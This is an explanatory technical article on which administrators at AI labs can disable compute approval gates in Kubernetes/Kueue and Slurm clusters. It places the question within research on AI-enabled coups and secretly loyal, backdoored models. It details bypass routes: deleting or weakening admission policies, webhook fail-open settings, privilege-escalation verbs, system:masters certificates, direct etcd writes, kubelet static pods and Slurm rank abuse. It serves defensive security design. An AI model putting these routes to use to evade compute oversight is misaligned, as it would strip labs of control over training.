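# Who can reconfigure an AI lab's cluster scheduler and switch off its approval gates

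## The approval gate and the people who administer it

AI labs train their models on clusters, which are large groups of networked computers shared by many teams. A cluster scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run on which machines, and when. An approval gate is a rule in or beside the scheduler that blocks any job above a certain size until someone approves it. A lab might want one to protect its budget, or because the next big training run could produce a model that the lab is not ready to have.

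The approval gate is part of the cluster's configuration, which the cluster's administrators can change. The scheduler and the lab's rules determine how many of them could switch off the gate and whether a colleague would have to agree first.

An approval gate could back up a decision like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The AI company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can keep to such a decision without a gate as long as nobody submits the job, but with a gate the cluster rejects the job even if somebody does. An impatient insider might think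 there was much to gain by submitting it, since Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How a large job starts

Suppose a researcher wants 5,000 processors for two months at a lab that runs Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, with Kueue, an add-on that puts large jobs in a queue. The job waits until it satisfies the queue's rules. Other schedulers, such as Slurm, also make jobs wait until they satisfy the rules, though the names and limits differ.

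The researcher sends a description of the job to the control plane, the services that hold the cluster's settings and send instructions to its machines. A program called the API server checks that the researcher's account may create jobs and that the description makes sense. An admission policy can reject the job at this point. If the job is accepted, the API server writes it to the state store, the database where the control plane keeps its settings and records. Kubernetes uses a database called etcd, which holds all of the API server's data, so the jobs and the rules about them are stored in the same place.

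Before it runs, a job waits in a queue that draws on a fixed budget of processors. Kueue's *Admission* describes what follows as two phases. In the first, Kueue checks whether the budget can cover the job and, if it can, reserves the processors so that no other job takes them. In the second, the job must pass the admission checks, which are extra conditions that an administrator has attached to the queue. Some checks come with Kueue, and a lab can write its own.

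Kueue's admission checks are a natural place for an approval gate. According to Kueue's *Admission Check*, the checks run at the same time, and each is Pending, Ready, Retry or Rejected. A job can start only when every check is Ready. A lab's approval check would stay Pending until an authorised person approved the job. Kueue provides only the general mechanism, so the lab would have to add the approval check itself.

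Once Kueue admits the job, another part of the control plane creates its pods, the small units in which Kubernetes runs software, and the Kubernetes scheduler assigns each pod to a machine. Red Hat, which sells its own build of Kueue, lists the steps in that order. According to *No Idle GPUs*, an account by the AI video company Runway of how it manages its research cluster, Kueue controls whether a job starts and the Kubernetes scheduler controls where it runs. An approval gate affects whether the job starts.

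If a queue refers to a check that does not exist, or whose controlling program is not active, Kueue marks the whole queue inactive. This failure is inconvenient but safe, because it stops work. A temporary gap in the gate is riskier, because when an administrator adds a check to a queue, Kueue does not evict the jobs it has already admitted. Those jobs keep running unless the new check later returns Retry or Rejected. If a queue has no gate for ten minutes, a job admitted in that time can train for two months if nobody goes back to review what started.

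### Submitting, approving and changing the rule

It is easy to run together three powers over the researcher's job.

Submitting a job requires permission to create jobs, which hundreds of people at a lab may have. If the approval gate works, that permission only lets them place a job in the queue. An approver then decides whether that job can run, and the decision ought to leave a record with the approver's name on it. Anyone can change the approval requirement for all jobs at once if they can edit the queue's list of checks, the job size above which approval applies, or the program that reports whether an approver has agreed.

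An administrator who can switch off the approval gate can run a job without anyone approving it. Searching the approvals won't turn up a suspicious one, because the job never needed approval. However carefully a lab chooses its approvers, the gate is only as effective as the lab's control over its administrators.

A gate's design can also unintentionally give the powers to the same people. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* describes a hold that keeps a job from reaching the budget stage. Kueue accepts the hold only when someone creates the job, and afterwards allows only its removal. The hold is useful for coordinating work, but it would be a weak approval gate unless something else in the cluster requires it, because it relies on the submitter to ask for it.

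A person usually gets the power to change the approval rule through a role, which is a named set of permissions that an administrator attaches to an account. The built-in Kubernetes role cluster-admin permits every action on every object in the cluster, so its holder can submit requests, approve them and rewrite the rule. Programs can also hold roles through service accounts, which are identities that programs use and which can carry the same rights as a person. Anyone who can control such a program can use its rights, so a list of human administrators will leave out some of the people who can change the rule.

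Standing access is always active. The alternative is access that a person requests when needed and that expires after an hour or a day. Labs may also reserve emergency access for outages.

Many engineering teams practise configuration as code. They keep the cluster's settings as text files in a shared repository that records every version, and software applies those files to the running system. Changing the gate then means changing a file, and the team can set the repository to require a second engineer's review. However, anyone who can edit the cluster directly can change the gate without that review.

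### The argument from AI-enabled coups

Budget overruns and broken promises are reason enough to care about the gate, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a far more serious one. In this report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI would let one person or a very small group seize control of a country, and that the leaders of AI projects are among the people best placed to do it.

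They start from the premise that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and an engineer can go to the press. AI systems that did all of those jobs and answered to one person would remove this check. Inside a lab, a chief executive might replace employees with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them ended up running military equipment. Meanwhile, senior people could keep the most powerful models to themselves, demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity, and direct more of the lab's computing power to their own projects.

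The scheduler matters here because it controls access to computing power. However, *AI-Enabled Coups* does not rely on any weakness in cluster software, and its scenarios require AI much more capable than what existed when it came out in April 2025. The paper said then that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

Other work covers parts of this problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a next-generation system and gradually turn it to personal ends. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests whether audits that examine a model's behaviour without looking inside it can detect secret loyalties. The researchers built models with such loyalties at three sizes. Auditors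 did better when they knew whom the model served, but detection stayed low overall. Monitoring the training data worked much better and reliably identified the poisoned samples. If that holds for larger models, secret loyalties are best stopped inside the lab, during training.

The safeguards Forethought proposes are mostly of that kind, and they must hold against "even the most senior insiders". Different teams should control different stages of development (separation of duties). More than one person should review all the code that goes into a model. Strict access controls should prevent tampering, and the lab should take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places so that later changes can be detected. A designated team should try to defeat these safeguards under realistic conditions. People outside the lab should know how it uses its computing power.

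An approval gate applies separation of duties to the cluster if the people who administer it are not the people requesting processors. The coup argument only partly supports such a gate, because the gate checks job size and a secret loyalty might need only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model and usually takes a small fraction of the computing power. Forethought acknowledges in its own report that researchers fine-tune models constantly, and that any such job could produce a model that acts against its rules. A gate set to catch giant jobs would let these through. The argument applies more strongly to the administrators, because someone whose role is broad enough to rewrite this rule can probably rewrite others, including the ones that protect the weights and the logs.

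### The case for leaving the administrators alone

An engineer who runs clusters might find these concerns exaggerated. The lab hired and vetted the administrators and chose to trust them, their colleagues watch the same dashboards, and the systems keep logs. Someone also has to be able to fix the cluster when it breaks. Runway reports that when Kueue's view of the cluster differs from the Kubernetes scheduler's, the result is "some of the most confusing debugging sessions of your life". Few people would want to collect signatures during one. Forethought acknowledges that many of its proposed security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk.

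Monitoring is a stronger safeguard here than against most insider threats. A thief who copies a model's weights is done once the copy is out, but someone who starts an unapproved two-month run has to keep thousands of processors busy while other teams want them, and whoever notices on the third day can still stop it. On a busy cluster, though, an unapproved run looks like an approved one until someone compares the list of running jobs with the list of approvals. Someone other than the administrator who switched off the gate should make that comparison.

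Trust in the people who administer the gate is the weaker part. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, grants that severe legal consequences deter insiders to some degree, but adds that those who do act are more likely to succeed because they have legitimate access and know the system well. It singles out executives for particular scrutiny, citing Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that because systems locked down against insiders are cumbersome to work with, organisations will plausibly stay exposed at the highest levels of clearance. Its example is an invented co-founder and lead security engineer, someone a lab would trust with full access, who grows so attached to an AI that he helps get its weights out of the company. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how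 often this happens.

Someone must be able to change the gate to make repairs, but that doesn't mean one person should be able to change it alone, or when nothing is broken. A lab can require a second signature outside emergencies, grant the right by the hour, or at least send the alarm to someone else. All of these slow work somewhat. Forethought has a good argument for finding safeguards that hardly slow anyone down, since a leader will struggle to justify removing them. The same report suggests that many people who might abuse their position are opportunists who act only when they get an easy chance. A safeguard that a determined insider could defeat may still stop most of them.

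### What to ask of each system

A list of who holds the right to change the approval gate has to include service accounts, the people who can direct those accounts, and anyone who can grant themselves the right.

Under multi-party approval, a second person must agree to a change before it takes effect. Software that blocks changes without this agreement is a stronger safeguard than a written policy requiring it. Two people can still conspire, but one of them has to take the risk of raising the subject first.

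A log of changes to the approval gate helps only if someone reads it and the person who made a change cannot edit the log.

Anyone who has any way to disable the gate without another person's prior agreement can act alone, even if they are certain to be discovered the next morning. The prospect of discovery affects how likely they are to try, and discovery itself limits how long the job runs.

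## Kubernetes: who can remove an admission policy

On a Kubernetes cluster, the approval gate's settings are ordinary objects that an administrator can edit. A lab can add an admission policy that rejects such edits and large jobs that bypass the gated queue. But the policy is also an object that somebody has permission to delete.

An admission policy acts when the API server receives a request to create, change or delete an object. Kueue's decision to admit a job is a separate, later step.

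### Roles only add rights

Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC) to control who may do what. Each permission in a role combines a verb, such as create or delete, with a kind of object. The role has no effect until an administrator creates a binding, which connects it to people, groups or service accounts. A binding applies either to the whole cluster or to one namespace, a named compartment that might belong to a single research team. Admission policies and the Kueue queues that hold the budget sit outside any namespace, so changing them requires a cluster-wide binding, and a team lead with full control of only one team's namespace can't change the policy.

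Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes permissions as "purely additive". Someone with two roles can do everything that either role permits, and a role cannot contain a prohibition. A lab therefore cannot let its infrastructure engineers keep cluster-admin and use another role to stop them from deleting one particular policy. It would have to replace cluster-admin with a new role that lists everything else they need. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide for customers of Google's managed Kubernetes service, similarly recommends working out the exact permissions needed instead of granting cluster-admin. Writing such a role is tedious, and the engineers will probably discover any missing permissions during an outage.

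An authorization webhook can stop a cluster-admin from deleting the policy, which a role can't do. The webhook is a program outside the API server that receives a description of a request and sends back a decision. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, the API server can consult several authorizers in a set order, and the first one to approve or deny a request determines the outcome. The webhook therefore has to come before RBAC, which would approve the deletion. The order is part of the API server's startup configuration, so nobody can change it through the API. The lab also has to choose whether the API server denies the request when the webhook doesn't answer or passes it on to RBAC, which would approve it.

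### The group that skips authorization

Neither kind of check applies to system:masters, a built-in group whose members have unrestricted access to the API server. The API server never sends their requests to an authorization webhook and never checks their roles. The group is also bound to cluster-admin by default, but deleting that binding doesn't reduce its members' access. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against adding anyone to the group.

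A lab can't look up who belongs to system:masters, because Kubernetes keeps no membership list. A person usually belongs by holding a client certificate, a signed file that proves who they are, with the group's name written in it, so the lab has to find the certificates to find the members. Kubernetes can't revoke a single client certificate. To remove a member, the lab must wait for the certificate to expire or replace the certificate authority that signed it. Anyone with the authority's private key can sign more certificates. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, says that a person with that key file has persistent access at the level of cluster-admin.

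Some of these certificates exist on almost every cluster that a lab sets up itself. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes PKI, kubeconfig Users, CSR and Certificate Renewal* explains that kubeadm, the standard setup tool, creates one for emergencies and leaves it in a file on the first control-plane machine. An engineer would use it if someone had broken the bindings that give administrators their normal access. The certificate carries the name "kubernetes-super-admin", so a log of its use would show that name, and the lab would have to work out which engineer had the file. Kubernetes' *PKI certificates and requirements* lists another of these certificates, which the API server uses to contact the other machines. Root access to a control-plane machine, meaning complete control of its operating system, therefore usually gives membership of system:masters.

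The Kubernetes guide to admission control describes a built-in check, on by default, that rejects any request through the API for a client certificate in this group. The check stops an ordinary user from gaining membership this way, but it doesn't affect someone who already has the signing key.

### Smaller rights that lead to cluster-admin

To stop users from raising their own privileges, Kubernetes lets them create or edit a role, or bind it to someone, only if they already hold every permission in it. Three verbs create exceptions. The *escalate* verb lets a user write permissions they lack into a role, *bind* lets them assign a role they don't hold to themselves or anyone else, and *impersonate* lets them send requests as another user, with that user's rights.

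How dangerous these verbs are depends on how an administrator limits them. An administrator can limit *bind* to named roles. The official example lets a user grant three ordinary roles within one namespace, which doesn't threaten a cluster-wide policy. Without such a limit, *bind* covers cluster-admin, so any role that includes it is effectively an administrator's role. The Kubernetes guide sensibly recommends that administrators do their daily work from a low-privileged account with impersonation rights, to reduce accidental changes. But anyone listing the people who could remove the policy should count that account as an administrator's.

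Permission to create pods in a namespace also gives a user the rights of every service account there, because a pod can run under any of them. Nearly every researcher needs to create pods, directly or through a job. If the lab's deployment software holds cluster-admin and runs in a namespace that researchers also use, each of those researchers is in effect a cluster administrator. Running the software in a separate namespace prevents this. The Kubernetes developers recommend such separation because they consider boundaries within a namespace weak.

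Old bindings can also create unexpected administrators. If a lab deletes a departing engineer's account but leaves the binding in place, a new account with the same name inherits the rights. The Kubernetes guide and Google Cloud recommend regular reviews for this reason.

The API server has a built-in query that checks whether a given account may delete a given policy. A "yes" is reliable, but a "no" covers only the account's current rights, which could change a minute later if the account has *escalate* or *bind*.

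### An administrator's job still has to pass

The API server authorizes a request based on the user, the verb, and the object's kind, name and namespace. Authorization doesn't check the object's contents, so it can't distinguish a job for 8 processors from one for 5,000. A rule about job size has to be applied later, during admission, when the contents can be checked.

Admission controllers examine the content of a request. Those that can modify the object run first, so the others, which can only accept or reject it, check its final form. A single rejection ends the request.

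At the admission stage, a cluster-admin who submits a job for 5,000 processors gets the same rejection as a researcher, unless the policy contains an exemption. The same is true of a member of system:masters, because that group bypasses authorization but not admission.

The API server can enforce an admission policy by evaluating a short expression itself or by calling an admission webhook, an outside program that returns a decision. In both cases, the policy's configuration is normally an object in the state store. An administrator who can't get a job past the policy can usually delete that object and submit the job again. That takes two requests, and neither needs a second person's approval, because Kubernetes roles have no setting that requires it.

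### Disabling a policy without deleting it

Anyone watching for the gate's removal would set an alarm on deletion, but smaller edits can have the same effect.

Someone can weaken an admission policy without removing it by changing which namespaces it covers. An official example rejects privileged containers, which have wide access to the machine they run on, in every namespace except kube-system, where the cluster's own components run. A size policy could have a similar list of exceptions, and adding a namespace to that list would exempt all the jobs there. Some rules select namespaces by label instead, so anyone who can change a namespace's labels has some control over where the rule applies, even without permission to edit the rule. The Kubernetes developers warn about this for the built-in pod security rules.

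An admission webhook also has a setting that determines what happens when its program fails to answer. The API server rejects the request if the setting is *Fail* and lets it through if the setting is *Ignore*, so under *Ignore* a crash removes the gate without anyone editing a policy. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design document discussed below, recommends *Ignore* while a team first introduces a webhook and again for isolating faults, but someone may forget to change it back afterwards. Under *Fail*, a broken webhook can stop everyone's work, which will put the on-call engineer under pressure to switch to *Ignore*. A counter in the API server's metrics shows how many requests have gone through because a webhook failed, and the lab can set an alarm on it.

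A policy can also read its threshold from another object, such as a ConfigMap, which holds a few settings, so that the lab can raise the limit without editing the policy. Anyone who can edit the ConfigMap can then raise the limit from 1,000 processors to 100,000, and the policy will still look intact. Similarly, anyone who can deploy the program behind a webhook can deploy a version that approves everything.

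The lab therefore needs alarms on the policy, its binding and everything they depend on. It could also submit an oversized test job every hour and raise an alarm if the cluster accepts it. This test would catch most of these changes, even if nobody had anticipated them, but it would miss an exemption for another namespace or user.

### The self-protection gap

For most of Kubernetes' history, administrators could not protect an admission policy with a second policy that rejects changes to the first. The API server does not apply admission webhooks or policies to requests that change admission webhooks or policies. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* calls this the self-protection gap.

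The developers left the gap on purpose. If a webhook could reject changes to its own configuration, one bad edit might make it reject every attempt to repair it, and nobody could fix the cluster through the API. Because of the gap, nothing at the admission stage can stop a user with the right to delete a policy from doing so.

*KEP-5793* considers other remedies. One was to add prohibitions to RBAC, so that a role could take away a right. The developers rejected this because RBAC would need a significant redesign, with far-reaching consequences for other components, to solve one specific problem. Teams could also build their own rules into the API server's program, but few operators want to maintain a custom version. Outside tools, including GitOps, could restore a deleted policy, but a large job could start before they do. Because Kueue leaves running jobs alone when someone adds a check,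 that job might then keep running.

### Policies on the API server's disk

In May 2026, the group that maintains the API server announced another solution in *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted*. An administrator writes a policy in a file on the API server's own disk instead of creating it through the API. Kubernetes 1.36 introduced this as an alpha feature, the earliest stage of public testing. A proposal from April 2020 introduced the idea, but only for webhooks. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal, revived it in January 2026 and added policies that the API server evaluates itself.

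At startup, the API server reads every policy file in the directories its configuration specifies. It isn't ready for requests until all the files have loaded, and it doesn't start if any of them is invalid. After that, it watches the files for changes and, by default, also checks them every minute in case it missed one. If a new version is valid, it replaces the old one in a single step. If not, the API server keeps the old version and logs an error, so an accidental mistake in a file doesn't switch the policy off.

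Loading policies from disk at startup also protects a cluster that a lab has just built or restored from a backup, when the API server can begin accepting requests before anyone has recreated the ordinary policies. Policies on disk are active from the first request and keep working if the state store is unavailable.

The API server evaluates the policies on disk before any others. They don't appear in the API, so no role can edit or delete them through an API request. They are also the only policies the API server applies to changes to admission configuration, which closes the self-protection gap. If one of them blocks something it shouldn't, an engineer can correct the file, so there is no risk of a permanent lockout.

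Such a policy cannot refer to objects in the cluster. The developers list this as a drawback, but it is partly an advantage for an approval gate, because the size threshold has to be in the file itself, where nobody can raise it by editing a ConfigMap.

A lab could write its gate's rules directly in these files, or it could use one file to protect policies that it keeps as ordinary objects. The official example does the latter with a label. When the API server receives a request to update or delete admission configuration, it checks the object as it was before the change and rejects the request if the object has a label marking it as protected. An administrator can't get around this by removing the label first, because removing it is itself an update to a protected object.

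The example in the Kubernetes announcement covers four kinds of object. The version in the reference documentation covers six, adding policies that modify requests and the bindings for those policies. A lab that copied either version would have to label each policy's binding as well as the policy, since a policy without a binding does nothing. It would also need separate rules for the queue, any ConfigMap that an ordinary policy reads, and the program behind any webhook, none of which count as admission configuration.

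### Whether an administrator can still remove them

The announcement promises platform teams that a cluster admin can't remove their baseline policies, "accidentally or otherwise". That is true for requests through the API, but the power to switch off the gate now belongs to whoever can change the files.

On a cluster that the lab runs itself, anyone with root access to a control-plane machine can edit the policy. They can also remove the directory from the API server's configuration and restart the server, which turns off every policy in that directory. Few labs edit such files by hand. The announcement suggests distributing them with configuration management tools such as Ansible or Puppet, which copy settings to many machines at once, so anyone who can change what those tools distribute can also change the policy. It also mentions mounted ConfigMaps, which are API objects. If the files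 come from a ConfigMap, the administrators of whichever cluster holds it can change the policy too.

A cluster-admin may also be able to gain root access. The Kubernetes guide to good practice notes that users who can run privileged pods can use them to reach the underlying machine. If control-plane machines accept pods from users, a cluster-admin can reach the files on those machines this way. A policy on disk can reject privileged pods, but the official example exempts kube-system, where a cluster-admin can also create pods. To keep cluster-admins separate from people with root access, the lab has to narrow that exemption to the components that need it, or run the control plane on machines where the cluster can't place pods.

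How much the feature helps depends on whether different people hold cluster-admin and root on the control plane. In a small infrastructure team, the same five engineers probably hold both. The feature then prevents accidents and adds a step for anyone removing a policy deliberately, but any of the five can still do it alone. In a lab where forty people have cluster-admin and six can log in to the control plane, the number who can remove a policy alone could fall from forty to six. The lab could then require a second person's approval for those logins or for changes to the files, which is much easier to arrange for six people than for forty.

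Large clusters usually have several API servers, and each reads its own files, which Kubernetes doesn't synchronise. If the files differ, the result of a request depends on which server handles it, so the policy is only as secure as the least protected machine. Each server publishes a fingerprint of its current files in its metrics, and an alarm on any mismatch between the fingerprints would reveal a change to one server. If someone makes the same change on every server, the fingerprints will still match, so the lab should also compare them with the fingerprint of the version it approved.

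The developers acknowledge that the feature reduces visibility. Users can't list the policies on disk through the API, so an auditor with permission to read every object in the cluster couldn't confirm that the gate's policy exists using the API alone. The auditor would have to check the metrics or logs, get access to the machine, or submit a job that the policy should reject.

The feature was off by default in version 1.36. Kubernetes (2026) announced on 26 August that version 1.37 moved it to beta, and the project's list of feature settings shows it as on by default from that version. Upgrading alone adds no protection, because a cluster has no policies on disk until someone writes the files and points the API server at them. Version 1.37 is still the newest release, with 1.38 due on 16 December 2026. Before they call the feature stable, the developers want feedback from at least two production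 users and stable use in production over at least two releases.

A cautious lab has some reason to wait before using a beta feature. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*, the project's general hardening guide, warns that alpha and beta features may have bugs that create vulnerabilities, and advises disabling any that a cluster doesn't use. But if a lab needs the gate, waiting leaves it with a policy that any cluster-admin can delete, which seems worse than the risk of a bug.

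### Beneath the API

All of these controls apply only to requests that go through the API server. etcd, the state store, is a separate program that accepts connections from any client with the right certificate. According to the hardening guide, write access to etcd is equivalent to root on the entire cluster, and someone with read access can gain further rights fairly quickly.

According to a Kubernetes security guide (2018), the API server validates a pod before writing it to etcd. The scheduler then assigns machines to pods that don't have one. Nothing checks the pod again in between, so the control plane treats whatever is in etcd as already approved. Someone who can write directly to etcd can create workloads that no admission policy has checked, change the access rules, or remove the gate's settings. Policies stored on the API server's disk don't prevent this, because the API server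 never receives a request to evaluate.

Access to etcd is also all or nothing in practice. The Kubernetes page on ways around the API server says that etcd has a feature for limiting what each client may do, but no implementation of it is widely accepted. Any certificate from an authority that etcd trusts typically gives full access to the data. Even a certificate issued only for checking whether etcd is running usually lets its holder read and write everything.

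On a cluster that the lab runs itself, the people who can remove an admission policy include everyone with root access to a control-plane machine, because the certificate and key that the API server uses to connect to etcd are stored there. They also include anyone who holds the signing key of a certificate authority that etcd trusts, and whoever runs the backup software, which is the only other client that needs to connect to etcd. People who restore backups can also remove a policy, because a restore replaces the cluster's settings with older ones. If the backup was made before the policy was added, the restored cluster won't have it. A policy stored on disk would survive the restore because it was never in etcd.

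Root access to the worker machines, where jobs run, is a lesser power, but it lets someone run software on those machines regardless of the gate. Each worker has an agent called the kubelet that starts its pods. The kubelet can also start pods from a local file without instruction from the API server, and it runs them even if they fail admission control. For a run on 5,000 processors, someone would need root on hundreds of machines and would have to keep the scheduler from giving the same processors to other jobs. The Kubernetes developers recommend turning off the local-file function on machines that don't need it and restricting access to the files on machines that do.

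### Self-run and managed control planes

A lab can instead rent a managed service, such as Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) or Amazon's EKS, in which the cloud provider runs the control plane. The lab's engineers can use the API, but they normally can't log in to the machines behind it or connect to etcd. The provider's engineers have this lowest-level access.

| Power | Self-run cluster | Managed service |
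|---|---|---|
| Delete an ordinary admission policy | Holders of cluster-admin or equivalent rights | The same people, plus anyone whose cloud permissions include those rights |
| Change a policy on the API server's disk | Root on the control plane; managers of the tools that distribute the files | The provider's staff |
| Write directly to etcd | Root on the control plane; holders of a certificate that etcd trusts | The provider's staff |
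| Build a second cluster without the gate | Whoever controls the machines | Owners of the cloud account |

The cloud provider's staff probably pose less risk to the approval gate than the lab's own staff. They have little reason to start the lab's next training run, and a lab insider who wanted their help would have to recruit someone at another company. This resembles separation of duties, even if nobody planned it. But the provider's internal rules determine how many of its employees can reach the cluster's control plane and whether a colleague has to approve. The lab can read what the provider publishes about those rules but has little means of checking them.

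The owners of the lab's cloud account are a more immediate concern, and they are easy to leave off a list of cluster administrators. Cloud permissions can also apply inside the cluster. On GKE, a person with a broad enough cloud role can delete admission policies even if no binding in the cluster mentions them. On EKS, someone who can edit the cluster's access entries can make themselves a cluster administrator. Account owners can also create another cluster without a gate and move the machines to it. An alarm on the original policy would not go off, though the lab would see the original cluster shrink.

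GKE puts every user who signs in with a Google account, including any Gmail user, in a built-in group called system:authenticated. An engineer might assume from the name that the group contains only the lab's staff and bind a role to it. Google Cloud advises customers never to bind roles to this group.

A managed service also limits which safeguards a lab can add. Policies on disk and authorization webhooks both require changes to the API server's configuration, so the lab can use them only if the provider offers a setting for them. Otherwise, its admission policies remain objects that a cluster-admin can delete. A lab on a managed service may therefore have dozens of people who can remove a policy, even if none of them can write to etcd. It should put most of its effort into reducing the number of cluster-admins and cloud account owners.

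### Protecting etcd and the logs

For a self-run cluster, the official advice is first to set up a firewall that lets only the API server reach etcd, with an exception for backup software if the lab uses it. Both ends of the connection should authenticate with certificates. The authority that signs etcd's certificates should sign nothing else, because etcd accepts any certificate from an authority it trusts. If the lab used one authority for everything, a certificate issued for an unrelated service could give access to etcd.

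The API server can encrypt sensitive objects before writing them to etcd, and the Kubernetes developers recommend encrypting backups too. Someone who steals a backup then can't read the credentials in it and use them to become an administrator. Encryption is little protection against an engineer with root on the API server's machine, since the API server has to be able to decrypt the same data.

Audit logs record each request to the API server and who sent it, if the lab has enabled them and configured them to cover the relevant objects. Deleting the gate's policy, changing *Fail* to *Ignore* and binding someone to cluster-admin are all API requests, so the log can show which account made each change. The hardening guide recommends archiving the log on a secure server. People who don't administer the cluster should control that server, and the log should reach it within seconds, because an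 administrator with root on the control plane could edit any entry that hasn't been copied yet.

The audit log does not record direct writes to etcd or commands sent straight to a kubelet. The kubelet commands also skip admission control. The *nodes/proxy* right lets someone send them, and even the version that looks read-only is enough to run commands in any container on the machine. The Kubernetes developers advise granting narrower rights instead.

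The audit log also misses changes to policy files, because an engineer makes them directly on the machine rather than through the API. To detect a change, the lab needs the fingerprints in the API server's metrics or separate software that watches the files. Someone with root on that machine may be able to interfere with both. The interference would be harder to hide if another team ran a monitoring system elsewhere that raised an alarm when the metrics stopped arriving.

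## Slurm: what root, administrators, operators and coordinators can change

SchedMD develops Slurm, an open-source scheduler that universities and national laboratories run on their supercomputers and AI companies also use for training. Slurm has a few fixed ranks, whereas Kubernetes lets an administrator assemble each role from small permissions. Slurm keeps some of its rules in a database and others in files. Who can switch off an approval gate depends mostly on whether the lab puts it in the database or in a file.

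### The database and the files

The scheduler is a program called slurmctld, which accepts jobs, holds them in a queue and assigns machines to them. The accounting service, slurmdbd, connects it to an SQL database that stores users, limits and records of past jobs. Most other settings are in two text files, slurm.conf for the scheduler and slurmdbd.conf for the accounting service.

In the database, each user belongs to one or more accounts. An account is a budget, usually a team's, and one account can contain others. A lab can set limits on a whole account or on a single user within it. The lab can also define a quality of service (QOS), which is a class of jobs with its own limits and privileges, and decide who may use that QOS.

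slurmctld keeps its own copy of the limits. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, it works from that copy when slurmdbd stops responding, so a crash of the accounting service doesn't open the gate in the way that a failed webhook can in Kubernetes.

A more likely problem is that a limit never applied. Slurm ignores every limit in the database unless a line in slurm.conf turns on enforcement, and that line is absent by default. A lab could set a cap, see it listed in the database, and still have no working gate. This is easy to check. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* says that all Slurm users must be able to read the configuration file, because many of Slurm's commands use it.

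### The ranks

The two accounts with complete control of the scheduler are root and SlurmUser, the account that slurmctld runs under. Anyone who can log in as root on the scheduler's machine can also rewrite the configuration files or replace the software.

SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three further ranks, which the lab assigns in the database. An Admin can change anything on the running scheduler as if they were root or SlurmUser, but the rank doesn't include a login to the machine or the right to edit its files. An Operator can add, change or remove any object in the database, including every limit, and can appoint other Operators without an Admin's involvement.

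Operators can also create reservations, which set machines aside for particular people or for maintenance. An engineer who becomes an Operator just to schedule maintenance can then change every cap in the database.

A person's Admin or Operator rank applies on every cluster connected to the same slurmdbd. An engineer who became an Operator to look after a small test cluster is therefore also an Operator on the main training cluster if both share a slurmdbd.

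A coordinator manages one account and its sub-accounts. Coordinators can add users, create sub-accounts, cancel jobs and change limits, but they can't raise a limit above the parent account's. SchedMD advises giving the role to a trusted person.

A lab may appoint coordinators without thinking about limits. Feinstein (2023), in *How to elevate a user for restricted semi-admin permissions*, asked SchedMD how Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory could let one person manage and cancel other people's jobs within a group. SchedMD's support engineer suggested making that person a coordinator, and Feinstein replied that it worked perfectly. But the role also let that person change limits, which Feinstein hadn't asked for. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* describes a setting, off by default, that stops coordinators from changing users, accounts, limits or other coordinators in the database. Coordinators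 should still be able to cancel jobs with it on, because it applies only to slurmdbd.

Some versions of Slurm have a flaw, CVE-2025-43904, that could let a coordinator promote a user to Admin. Releases 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11 fix it (Wickberg, 2025). A lab that still runs an unpatched version should count its coordinators as Admins.

### Which rank can loosen which gate

Slurm has no approval step like Kueue's admission checks, so a lab has to build the gate from other features. One option is a budget of processor time that doesn't refill. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for the command that edits the database, gives the example of an account with 100,000 processor-minutes. Once the account has used all of them, Slurm holds its waiting jobs until an administrator resets the count. Another option is a QOS whose jobs must name a reservation, so a large run has to wait until someone creates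 a reservation for it.

Both designs give the approver too much power, because whoever can approve a job can also change the rule. The person who resets the budget or creates the reservation is an Operator or an Admin, who can also raise the budget permanently or drop the reservation requirement.

A submission script separates them better. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* explains that slurmctld can run such a script on every new job, whichever command the user typed, and that the script can reject the job. A lab's script could check each job against a list of approvals that other people maintain. Only one copy of the script runs at a time, and slurmctld can do little else until it finishes, so a slow lookup would hold up the whole cluster. The list should therefore probably be a local file.

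Neither the Operator nor the Admin rank includes permission to edit the script. It is in the same directory as slurm.conf, and anyone who can write to that directory can change it. Slurm tries to reload the script for each job, so an edit that accepts every job takes effect with the next submission. Deleting the script is less effective, because slurmctld falls back on the last version that worked, and it won't start with an invalid script. The script also needs a separate check for changes to existing jobs, because Slurm handles those in a different function from new submissions.

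Edits to slurm.conf normally take effect when someone restarts the scheduler or reloads its configuration. An edit could therefore sit in the file for weeks until a colleague restarts the scheduler for an unrelated reason, and the restart log would identify the colleague instead of the person who made the edit. The lab should compare the file with its approved version before every restart.

slurm.conf can also limit how many machines a job may use in a partition, which is a named group of machines. Operators can't edit the file, but they can add a flag to a QOS that exempts its jobs from that limit. Putting the limit in a file doesn't keep it out of their reach.

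| Gate | Lowest rank or right that can loosen it |
|---|---|
| Limit on a user or sub-account | Coordinator, up to the parent account's limit |
| Limit on a top-level account | Operator |
| QOS limit or reservation requirement | Operator |
| Partition's limit on machines per job | Operator, through a QOS |
| Submission script | Write access to the script |
| Enforcement setting in slurm.conf | Write access to the file, followed by a restart or reload |

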